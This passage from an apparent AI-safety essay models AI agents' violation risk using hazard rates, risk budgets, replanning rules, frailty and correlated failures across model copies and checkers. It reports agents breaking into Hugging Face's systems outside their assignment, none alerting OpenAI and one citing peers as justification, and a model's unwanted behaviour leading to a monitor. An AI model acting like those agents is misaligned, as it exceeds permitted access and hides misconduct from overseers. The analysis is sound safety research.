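A pause reduces risk if someone uses it to fix the agent. For example, if the first run has a 0.1% risk and every restart halves the hazard, the total risk stays below 0.2% no matter how many runs follow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a pause. The company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs,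 and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. In a replay of a few earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is evidence that the hazard fell, but several weeks is too short a time to show that it will keep falling.

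Operators can also retire an agent and start a fresh one. The new agent has no violations on its record, but it continues the same *programme*, meaning the series of agents that do the job one after another. With a constant hazard of one in a million per step, replacing the agent every 1,000 steps gives each agent a 99.9% chance of finishing without a violation. The programme's half-life is still 693,000 steps, or 693 agents, the same as if one agent had done all the work.

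Replacing agents does help if the hazard rises with an agent's age. The table shows the programme's risk over a million steps for the agent whose hazard at its k-th step is k billionths.

| Steps before each replacement | Number of agents | Chance of a violation in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | above 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.9% |
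| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Replacement also changes the best time to stop. Without it, the operator in the earlier example should stop the agent at step 1,000. If a fresh agent costs $5 to set up, the cheapest plan is to replace the agent about every 100 steps. At that interval, set-up and expected losses each average about 5 cents per step. But even a new agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at its first step, so a programme that keeps replacing agents forever still fails almost surely.

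If the hazard falls with age, replacing agents increases the risk of failure. An agent with a hazard of 1/(k+1)² at step k has about a 50% chance of surviving its first 1,000 steps and is very unlikely to fail after that. If an operator replaces each survivor at that point, every new agent faces the high early hazard again, and the chance that ten agents in a row complete their 1,000 steps without failing is about 0.1%.

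The effect of a fresh start depends on what the operator replaces. A new copy of the same model has an empty context but the same underlying flaws, so the old copies' record is still evidence about it. A newly trained model may lack those flaws and have others, so the old model's record is weaker evidence about it. TechSpot reports that after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with additional alignment work.

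A risk budget must therefore cover the whole programme, and the step count must carry over from one agent to the next. If the designer uses the shrinking limits δ/(k(k+1)) but restarts at k = 1 with every new agent, each agent gets the whole budget δ. With a δ of 1%, the upper bound on the programme's total risk reaches 100% after 100 agents and no longer guarantees anything.

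## Planning with a fixed total risk

Control engineers use risk budgets to plan missions for aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Their software takes one limit on the probability of a violation over the whole mission and chooses which steps to take that risk on. This works well when the mission's length is known and the software plans only once, but it can fail badly if the software replans along the way and gives each new plan the full budget.

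### One limit for the whole mission

A mission-wide chance constraint keeps the probability of any violation during the mission within the risk budget δ. A planner can check a limit on a single step using only the probability of each state at that step. Checking the mission-wide constraint exactly requires considering the states at all N steps jointly, which usually involves an integral with no closed-form solution.

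*Boole's inequality*, used earlier for equal shares, avoids the integral. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a plan meets the mission-wide constraint if its per-step risk limits, δ_1, …, δ_N, add up to at most δ. Choosing the δ_k is called *risk allocation*, which Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced in 2008.

Many planners penalise violations instead of limiting their probability, but a penalty does not keep the risk below a chosen level. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, tested this with a simulated vehicle and an obstacle in 100 random positions. The planner minimised the control effort plus a penalty for being inside the obstacle. With a penalty of 1, the vehicle drove straight through the obstacle every time. With a penalty of 10,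 the chance of a collision ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was, and with a penalty of 100 it ranged from 0.9% to 12%.

### Giving risk to the steps that need it

Ono and colleagues explain risk allocation with the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. The driver cuts close to the wall at the corner, where this saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight, where going closer would save nothing.

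Suppose a robot passes a wall at a narrow gate and later another wall in a wide yard, with a risk budget of 1% for the trip. At each wall, its actual distance follows a bell curve around the planned distance, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If each wall gets an equal share of 0.5%, the robot must aim at least 2.58 standard deviations, or 25.8 cm, from each wall. If the gate gets 0.9% and the yard 0.1%, the minimum distances are 2.37 and 3.09 standard deviations, or 23.7 cm and 30.9 cm. If the gate leaves room to aim at most 24 cm from its wall, only the unequal split of these two allows a plan.

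*Iterative risk allocation* finds such shares by repeated planning:

1. Give every step an equal share of the budget.
2. Find the cheapest plan that meets all the limits.
3. Calculate the risk that this plan actually runs at each step. A step that uses less than its share has slack.
4. Take part of the unused risk from the steps with slack.
5. Give it to the steps where the plan lies right at its safety margin, because only there can a smaller margin reduce the cost.
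6. Plan again, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

The plan never gets worse from one round to the next, because the old plan still meets the new limits. Suppose the gate is wide enough for the equal-share plan, but every centimetre the robot keeps from the wall there slows it down. In the yard, its quickest route passes 30.9 cm from the wall anyway. If each round moves half of the unused risk, the shares change as follows.

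| Round | Share for the gate | Share for the yard | Distance required at the gate | Unused risk in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25.8 cm | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 24.6 cm | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 24.1 cm | 0.1% |
| Limit | 0.9% | 0.1% | 23.7 cm | 0 |

The robot can pass 2.1 cm closer to the wall at the gate without changing its route through the yard. But the method needs slack at one of the walls. If the robot also loses time for every centimetre of margin in the yard, the plan keeps only the required margin at both walls, and the shares stay equal. Equal shares are a poor split if, say, each centimetre adds seven times as much time at the gate as in the yard. Giving the gate 0.9% and the yard 0.1% would then be close to the best split. The loop also cannot start if no plan is possible with equal shares.

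Ono and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the shares and the route together. If errors follow a bell curve, the required margin is a convex function of the share for shares below 50%. If the permitted region is also convex, and the schedule and cost function are suitable, the whole problem is convex and standard software can find the best combination. Obstacles make the region non-convex, because the planner must choose which side to pass them on. The software then has to search through these choices, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of obstacles.

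### What better shares gain

Ono and colleagues compared several planners on a ten-step route around a randomly placed obstacle, with a risk budget of 1%. They ran each planner 100 times and estimated the true risk of every plan from a million simulated trips.

| Method | Mean risk | Mean cost | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shares, with correction of errors on the way | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
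| Best shares, without correction | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 seconds |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Plan fitted to 100 sampled disturbances | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

The planner with equal shares used only about 2% of the permitted risk, presumably because most steps were far from the obstacle and left their shares unused. Optimising the shares improved the objective value by about 8% but raised the risk more than fortyfold, to just under the limit. An optimising planner uses nearly all the risk it is permitted, so an operator who would prefer a lower risk has to set a lower limit.

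The sampling method found the plans with the best objective values, but it did so by exceeding the risk limit. It looks for a plan that fails on at most 1% of the sampled disturbances. With only 100 samples, it can find a plan that fails on at most one of them but on many disturbances outside the sample. A larger sample would help, but computing one plan with 300 samples took about 75 minutes, and using 1,000 exceeded the computer's memory.

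Ono and colleagues also planned simulated flights by a small personal aircraft in Massachusetts. They set separate limits for different kinds of failure: 10% for missing the right runway, 10% for missing the scenic part of the route, and 0.01% for entering a no-fly zone. An operator of AI agents could similarly allow a much higher probability of task failure than of a violation. An earlier planner that ignored uncertainty produced routes with a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone. The new planner reduced this to less than 0.003% but used 11% to 14% more control effort. The simulated disturbances followed the same bell curves that the planner assumed, so the results support the calculations but don't test whether real winds behave that way.

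### How much Boole's inequality overstates the risk

The sum in Boole's inequality is exact if no run goes wrong at more than one step, nearly exact if the steps are independent and the budget is small, and N times the true risk if the same runs go wrong at all N steps.

Suppose the robot's position sensor is misaligned and drifts the same way at both walls. With equal shares, a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors reduces the true risk from almost 1% to about 0.75%. If the errors are identical, the risk falls to 0.5%.

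Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the exact case, since hitting an obstacle at one moment does not usually mean hitting it at others. That depends on how finely the planner divides time. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, warn that using Boole's inequality may leave no feasible plan as time steps get finer. If a planner divides a 1% risk budget equally among 60 checks in a one-minute trip, each check needs a margin of 3.6 standard deviations. With a check every millisecond, the margin rises to 5.1, even though a robot hardly moves in a millisecond. If the steps are too coarse, the planner can miss obstacles between them. In one of Ono and colleagues' examples, the planned route appears to cut across an obstacle because the limits apply only to the positions at the time steps.

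Lew and colleagues instead simulate whole trips and record the worst moment of each. They require the average of these moments over the worst trips, for example the worst 1%, to be safe. At most 1% of trips can then be unsafe, and a trip with several unsafe moments counts only once. This requirement is stricter than a 1% limit on the risk, because it also depends on how bad the worst trips are. The guarantee holds as the number of simulated trips approaches infinity, so a plan based on few trips may still exceed the 1% limit.

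When errors follow a bell curve, greatly overstating the risk increases the required safety margin relatively little. Splitting a total risk of 1% equally over a million steps requires a margin of 5.6 standard deviations at each step. If all the errors were identical, 2.3 would be enough. In that case, adding up the risks of the steps overstates the total a millionfold, but the margin is only about 2.4 times as large as necessary. An AI agent usually can't reduce its risk so easily by adding a margin. If an operator has to show by testing that each step meets its share, a limit that is a million times stricter requires roughly a million times as many tests.

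### A fresh budget with every new plan

Long-running systems rarely follow their first plan to the end. In *model predictive control*, a standard method in engineering, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. If every new plan gets a full risk budget, the budget doesn't limit the total risk over the whole run.

Suppose an agent may take a total risk of 1% over the next 100 steps and divides it equally, at 0.01% per step. After each step, it plans the next 100 steps with a new 1% budget. Every plan stays within its limit, but the agent has a constant hazard of 0.01% per step and a half-life of about 6,900 steps. If taking risks early saves effort, each plan could put almost the whole 1% on its first step, which would reduce the half-life to about 69 steps.

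In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) optimise the shares of the total risk again at every step, so that a vehicle can take more risk where this helps and less where obstacles are close. Their method also chooses among 125 precomputed ways of correcting errors. The researchers approximate the bell-curve margins with functions that a fast solver can handle. In an example with one obstacle, their fastest version took 0.35 seconds on average to make a plan, while trying all 125 options took 224 seconds.

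Their example allows each plan to allocate up to 15% risk over the next ten steps, and the limit starts over with every new plan. A controller that took an equal share of that risk, 1.5%, at each step would have a 78% chance of a violation within 100 steps. The simulated vehicle probably ran far less risk than that, because the planner also penalizes allocated risk and the trips were short. But the 15% limit does not cap the risk of the whole trip. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg note that they did not address *recursive feasibility*, the property that a controller with a valid plan now will still have one when it next replans. Their method makes better use of the allowed risk within each plan, but an operator who wants to limit the total needs a further rule that connects the plans.

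### Carrying the remaining safety forward

Wang and Gros propose such a rule. It uses the *remaining mission safety*, the probability that the system will stay safe until the end of the mission, given its present state and plan. This starts as the probability that the whole mission will be safe and drops to zero after a violation.

In the robot example, suppose the errors at the two walls are independent. Before the gate, the remaining safety is 99.0%. With probability 0.9% the robot hits the gate wall and the remaining safety drops to zero. Otherwise it rises to 99.9%, since only the 0.1% risk in the yard is left. The average is

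0.991 × 99.9% + 0.009 × 0 = 99.0%,

the same as before. Wang and Gros prove that this always holds. As long as the system follows its plan, the remaining safety is conserved in expectation, although it rises and falls in individual runs.

A robot that has passed the gate therefore does not get a new 1% risk budget. Its chance of success has risen from 99.0% to 99.9%, but this rise offsets the runs that failed at the gate, where the chance fell to zero. If the robot replans for the yard with a full 1% budget, the risk of the whole trip rises from 1% to 1.9%.

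The rule for replanning at step k is that the new plan's remaining safety must be at least γ_k times what the old plan would give from the present state. Each γ_k is a number between zero and one that the designer fixes in advance. If the first plan has a mission safety of S_0, the safety of the whole mission, including all the changes of plan, is at least

S_0 × γ_1 × γ_2 × … × γ_(N−1).

If every γ_k equals one, replanning can never make the mission less safe. Smaller values let the controller give up some safety for a plan that scores better on its objective, and the product of the γ_k values limits how much safety it can give up in total.

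The controller always has a valid plan because it can keep its old one. Suppose a gust pushes a drone so close to a wall that its old plan has only an 80% chance of finishing safely, and no other plan is better. A controller that required a 99% chance from every state would have no permissible plan. Under Wang and Gros' rule, it can continue with the old plan because the mission's original safety probability already accounted for such gusts. The rule limits the share of missions that fail, but it does not guarantee every drone a 99% chance of finishing safely at every moment.

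Wang and Gros tested the rule on a simulated mission of 11 steps. The first plan had to have at least a 98% chance of staying safe, and each of the ten later plans could lower that chance by 1% of its current value, which guarantees at least 88.6% for the whole mission. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% stayed safe. The rate was higher than the guarantee because their planner uses a cautious sampling method that kept the risk far below the limit. For a convex problem with a 1% risk limit and 20 adjustable numbers, their formula requires about 6,800 samples, whereas the planner that exceeded its limit in Ono and colleagues' comparison used 100.

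The method requires every plan to extend to the end of the mission, and Wang and Gros leave shorter plans to future work. A ten-step plan can be safe throughout and still lead to danger afterwards, as with the database agent that never transfers to the copy. One solution is to require every short plan to end in an absorbing safe state or an invariant set, so that no risk remains after its last step. The controller must also estimate the remaining safety, which Wang and Gros do by simulation. For a mission that should be 99.9999% safe, a direct estimate takes millions of simulated runs at every replanning, and it can be no more accurate than the simulator.

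### A budget as part of the state

An agent can also track how much of its risk budget remains. Two runs may be in the same place with different amounts left, and the better action may then differ. Including the remaining budget in the state lets a policy distinguish these runs, which it cannot do from the place alone.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a budget for damage instead of probability. Each step causes either no damage or one unit, and the total must stay at or below a limit Δ with probability 1. In the smallest example, the agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory can't track how many times the agent has gone left, so the only such policy that obeys the limit goes right at once.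 Adding the number of units of damage still allowed to the state solves this problem, and Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs no other memory.

They also calculate the smallest budget k* with which each action is safe:

k*(state, action) = the largest value, over all possible next states, of (damage on the way + the smallest k* of any action there).

The calculation starts with every value at zero and applies this formula until the values stop changing. The agent may then take any action whose k* is no greater than its remaining budget. Like the deletion algorithm for finite models, the formula depends only on which transitions are possible. Castellano and colleagues assume that every run eventually ends.

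Suppose a database agent ends its run by moving its work to a safe copy, and each attempt at the move has a 5% chance of destroying a backup. The agent has some spare backups and must, with probability one, lose no more than those. If it still reaches the copy when a backup is destroyed, one spare is enough. If it has to start the move again after each loss, no finite number of spares is enough, because every attempt could fail. With three spares, the chance of four failures in a row is about six in a million, so the limit still does not hold with probability one.

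If the agent must learn which transitions are possible, zero estimates based on counts cause the same difficulty as before. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that the learning guarantee assumes a positive lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. The same overview describes Sauté RL, which also adds the remaining safety budget to the state and changes the agent's objective so that it learns to stay within the budget.

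Suppose an agent starts with a risk budget δ, subtracts the hazard of each action before taking it, and never takes an action whose hazard exceeds what is left. Its total probability of a violation is then at most δ. The probability that the first violation happens at step k is the average hazard at that step, counting runs that have already failed as zero. Adding this over all steps gives the average total that a run subtracts from its budget. No run can subtract more than δ, so the sum is at most δ. The agent can decide as it goes how to divide the budget among its actions.

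With a risk budget of 1% and a hazard of one in a million per step, the agent uses up its budget after 10,000 steps. It then needs a way to stop without further risk. If stopping has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, the agent must reserve that much of the budget and stop after 9,000 steps. It must also calculate its total risk from the true hazards or upper bounds on them. If it underestimates every hazard by a factor of ten, the guaranteed limit on total risk rises from 1% to 10%.

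Wang and Gros show that *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last step, can directly handle a penalty on risk if the penalty is proportional to the probability of a violation. It cannot directly handle a strict limit on risk across the whole mission, because the risks at different steps overlap. They prove that dynamic programming can still solve this problem exactly if the state includes an additional variable, but this variable is a whole function rather than a single number, which makes the calculation much harder.

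### Budgets for an endless run

An endless run can still have a fixed total risk if the risks allowed at each step have a finite sum, as in the shrinking schedules for an unknown horizon. The replanning rule also works here because, up to any given step, the run matches that of an agent that stops replanning there and follows its current plan forever. Wang and Gros' argument bounds that agent's risk, so the bound holds up to every step and therefore for the endless run. The first plan must have a positive chance of staying safe forever, and the fractions 1 − γ_k of remaining safety that later plans may give up must have a finite sum. A controller that may give up 1% of its remaining safety at every step has no such guarantee, because 0.99^n falls to zero as n grows.

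If a system is certain to fail eventually, as in a bounded space with bell-curve noise of fixed size, no allocation of the risk budget can prevent it. With a budget of 1% and the schedule δ/(k(k+1)), the required margin is 2.6 standard deviations at the first step, 5.6 at the thousandth, 7.7 at the millionth and 9.3 at the billionth. The margin grows slowly but without limit, so it eventually becomes too large for any bounded space.

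Margins this large also depend on the error following a bell curve far beyond the range anyone has measured. If the designer knows only the error's mean and standard deviation, a general bound called Cantelli's inequality gives a margin of √(1/δ_k − 1) standard deviations. For a share of 0.5%, the margin is 14.1 standard deviations instead of the bell curve's 2.58, and for the millionth step it is ten million instead of 7.7.

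An agent with a fixed limit on total risk can more easily run forever if it takes that risk to reach a place where it can keep running without any more. In the model without leaks, a 5% limit allows the database agent to transfer to the copy once, but not to return to the live database and transfer again.

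## Causes of failure shared between steps and between copies

A fixed average risk at every step does not make a violation certain if the violations at every step fall in the same runs. For example, an operator might set an agent's permissions once, before the run starts, and get them wrong in a fraction p of runs. If the wrong permissions make every step a violation and the right ones make none, the chance of any violation is p, however long the run lasts.

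### Average risk and hazard

Let p be the average risk at each of n steps, counting all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. The first step alone carries a risk of p, and Boole's inequality gives an upper limit of np, so

p ≤ chance of any violation ≤ the smaller of 1 and np.

The permissions example sits at the lower limit, because all its hazard falls on the first step.

Some language model errors have causes that last for a whole run. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for benchmark questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern when drawing one model's answers independently, but found one when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An agent's steps share much more, including its instructions, its tools and the model's weights.

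### Uncertainty about the agent

An unknown flaw in the agent is also a shared cause, because it is either present at every step or absent at every step. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being flawless and a 10% chance of having a hazard of one in a thousand. The risk at the first step is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The survival probability after n steps is

S_n = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n,

which falls towards 90% and never goes below it.

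| Steps | Survival, 10% chance of a flaw | Survival, constant hazard of one in 10,000 | Chance that an agent with no violations is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.05% | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 90.5% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 36.8% | 0.0005% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% | practically zero |

Over the first hundred steps the two survival columns are almost the same, so a short trial could not tell these cases apart.

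To get a general rule, let θ stand for everything about a run that stays fixed from the start, such as the weights and the permissions. Suppose that for a given θ the hazard at step k is a definite number h_k, always below one. The earlier condition then applies to each θ separately: the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever if its hazards have a finite sum, and no chance otherwise. Averaging over θ gives

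long-run survival = average of (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)(1 − h_3)…

Only cases with a finite total hazard contribute to this average, so the probability of long-run survival is at most the probability that the total hazard is finite. One is above zero exactly when the other is. They are equal if every finite total is zero, which is always true when each agent's hazard is constant, because a constant hazard adds up to zero if it is zero and to infinity otherwise.

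An agent whose total hazard is finite can still fail early. Suppose the good 90% of agents have a hazard of 1/(k+1)² at step k instead of zero. Each of them then has a 50% chance of never failing, so long-run survival is 45%, even though the total hazard is finite with probability 90%. Early violations account for the whole difference. If the operator counts only violations after step n, the chance of seeing none approaches 90% as n grows, because a finite total leaves almost no hazard for late steps.

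The plateau at 90% also depends on the good agents having no risk of failure. As with the leak in the database example, even a hazard of one in a trillion would eventually bring survival down to zero.

### Why the observed hazard falls

Statisticians call an unobserved difference of this kind *frailty*, a term they trace to Vaupel and colleagues in 1979. In the standard model, which *Long-Term Dagum-PVF Frailty Regression Model* (2023) applies to health data, each individual's hazard is a shared baseline hazard multiplied by a personal number z. If the baseline hazard has added up to H, an individual's probability of having survived is e^(−zH). The population's survival probability is the average of e^(−zH) across everyone in it.

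The frailest members of a group tend to fail first, so robust members make up a growing share of the survivors, and the group's hazard falls even if no member's hazard does. In the example with the 10% chance of a flaw, the observed hazard is one in 10,000 at the start, about one in 25,000 after 1,000 clean steps and about one in 200 million after 10,000, while the hazard of every flawed agent stays at one in a thousand. The same effect occurs in animals. According to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018), the death rate in most laboratory species climbs more slowly than the basic models predict, and this kind of selection can even flatten it at advanced ages.

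A falling observed hazard does not guarantee that any agent survives indefinitely. Suppose each agent has its own constant hazard h, equally likely to be any number between zero and one. The chance of surviving n steps, (1 − h)^n, averages 1/(n+1) across agents, so the observed hazard at step k is 1/(k+1). This is the same curve as in the earlier table, and failure is again certain, here because practically no agent has a hazard of exactly zero.

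The same curve can therefore come from agents that become safer with age or from a mixture of agents that never change. An operator who wants to start a fresh copy of a long-lived agent needs to know which explanation is correct, because the copy will start with a low hazard only if the original did.

*Shifting attention to old age* (2019), a study of human mortality, points out that survivors also become more alike, because selection removes the extremes. So an operator's oldest agents are a poor guide to how much newly started agents differ from one another.

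In a frailty model, a single number z can make one agent ten times as risky as another at every step. But *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) stresses that z cannot represent differences in when agents become risky. If 10% of agents have a flaw that appears only when their memory fills up after a million steps, the observed hazard may fall for a long time and then jump.

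### A million copies

Medical statisticians also use *shared frailty*, in which all members of a group have the same z. *Shared Frailty Models Based on Cancer Data* (2021) gives the examples of twins and paired organs such as kidneys. Copies of one AI model have even more in common than twins, because their weights are identical.

Suppose a million copies each take one step, with a one-in-a-million risk of a violation. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. If they always fail together, the chance is one in a million, but when it happens, every copy fails. The chance falls between these extremes when part of each copy's risk comes from a common cause that makes all copies fail at once and the rest is independent.

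| Share of the risk from the common cause | Chance of at least one violation | Chance that every copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | practically zero |
| 50% | 39% | 1 in 2 million |
| 90% | 9.5% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 1.01 million |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 1 in a million |

The expected number of violations is one in every row, but correlation makes the events fewer and larger. If the copies take one such step every day, the independent fleet has a violation on most days, usually one or two. The fully dependent fleet has a million violations in a single day about once every 2,700 years on average, and none on other days.

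Whether it is worse for copies to fail together or separately depends on the harm. A bank that can absorb a few wrong payments a day may not survive a million at once. But if the violation is leaking a secret that all the copies know, one leak does nearly all the damage, so a fleet whose copies fail together is much safer. If the earlier fleet of 10,000 copies always failed together, its half-life would be 8 days instead of 69 seconds.

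A shared cause that could occur on any given day still makes failure certain in the long run. An agent has a lasting chance of avoiding failure only if the cause is either present from the start or never arises, as with a flaw in the model's weights. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed and a million copies of it are running. If it is flawed, each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at each step, and if it isn't, there are no violations. At the first step, there is a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance of about 1,000. If each copy instead had its own independent 10% chance of being flawed, there would almost certainly be about 100 violations. The expected number is 100 in both cases.

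Copies with the same flaw don't have to fail at the same moment. Suppose the flaw gives each of a million copies a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation per step, and the copies meet the trigger separately. The first violation in the fleet then comes after each copy has run for about 1,000 steps, on average. Almost all the other copies have not yet failed, and the operator can stop them. The operator doesn't get this chance if one event, such as a faulty update, triggers the flaw in every copy at once.

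Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use bank regulators' tools to study fleets of agents that share a foundation model. They measure the average loss in the worst cases. In their theoretical model, sharing a foundation model keeps this loss above a floor that does not shrink as the fleet grows. The floor can even rise if there is an attacker, because one exploit works against every copy, so a larger fleet increases the attacker's gain without increasing the effort needed to find the exploit. Their numbers are illustrative, and the size of the floor for real agents is unknown.

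In a mass failure in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although this had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Shared weights were probably not the only reason none did, because the agents were in contact, and one justified carrying on partly by noting that its peers were doing the same.

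### Programs written separately

Engineers encountered correlated failure long before AI agents existed. One defence against software faults is to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions side by side and use the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

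The versions were very reliable individually: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. If each of the 27 had failed independently in one case in a thousand, the chance of seeing eight fail together in any of the million cases would have been about two in a trillion. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

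*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language did not prevent these shared failures. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

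Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average is about 173. Voting helped against outliers like this one, but much less against the mistake that programs shared. Nearly a third of all groups of three still failed on at least one input, and the worst group failed on 419.

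Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The versions also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a concern for safety if violations also happen mostly in unusual situations.

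### How strongly language models fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents running the same small model failed together. The agents worked on 6,000 retail and financial tasks with strict rules, such as transaction limits, and ordinary code checked whether the agents had followed the rules. The first agent failed on 39% of the tasks and the second on 37%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both did 90% of the time.

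The second agent received the first one's work, so some errors may have passed from one to the other. But in another set-up, copies that never saw each other's output also failed together in more than 80% of such cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the randomness of the models' answers low, which probably made the copies more alike.

The consequences are serious for an operator who uses one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models make the same error. If each errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err with probability

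p² + ρp(1 − p).

For a small p, the second term is much larger than the first unless ρ is tiny. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of dangerous actions get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 0.31%, so the second checker cuts the risk by a factor of about three instead of a hundred.

More votes cannot make up for strong correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from 15 models. The errors of two answers correlate at 0.91 if they come from the same model and at 0.59 if they come from different ones. If the errors of n equally accurate answers all correlate at r, averaging the answers is as good as averaging

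n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth 1.65 independent answers, and thirty from one model are worth 1.1. Even an unlimited number of answers from different models would be worth only about 1.7.

As with the steps of a run, the correlations between every pair of models do not determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and model A fails if the first shows heads and model B fails if the second does. A third model, C, could fail either when the coins match or when they differ. In both cases any two models fail independently of each other, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

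In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicts 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that estimates based on pairs can understate how often all the models fail together.

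All these experiments gave the models the same questions, so they measure the correlation that matters when one agent checks or outvotes another. Two copies that do different jobs meet different situations, so their violations on a given day may be much less correlated, even if they share every weakness.

### Do different models restore independence?

Using different models makes failures less correlated, but the remaining correlation is large. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model with one from another company, joint failures fell from 36.3% to 33.1%. If the agents had failed independently, the figure would have been 14%. Switching to a different company's model was not reliably better than switching to a different model from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI,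 Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

A less correlated checker may also be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of two models to read their judgements of the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that a majority vote of 15 models is right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

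Choosing models that produce text in different ways reduces majority-vote errors somewhat more than choosing them at random. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the responses of 38 models to open-ended prompts and selected the most varied groups of five. On unrelated benchmarks, majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups, which is a useful improvement but still leaves the models' errors far from independent.

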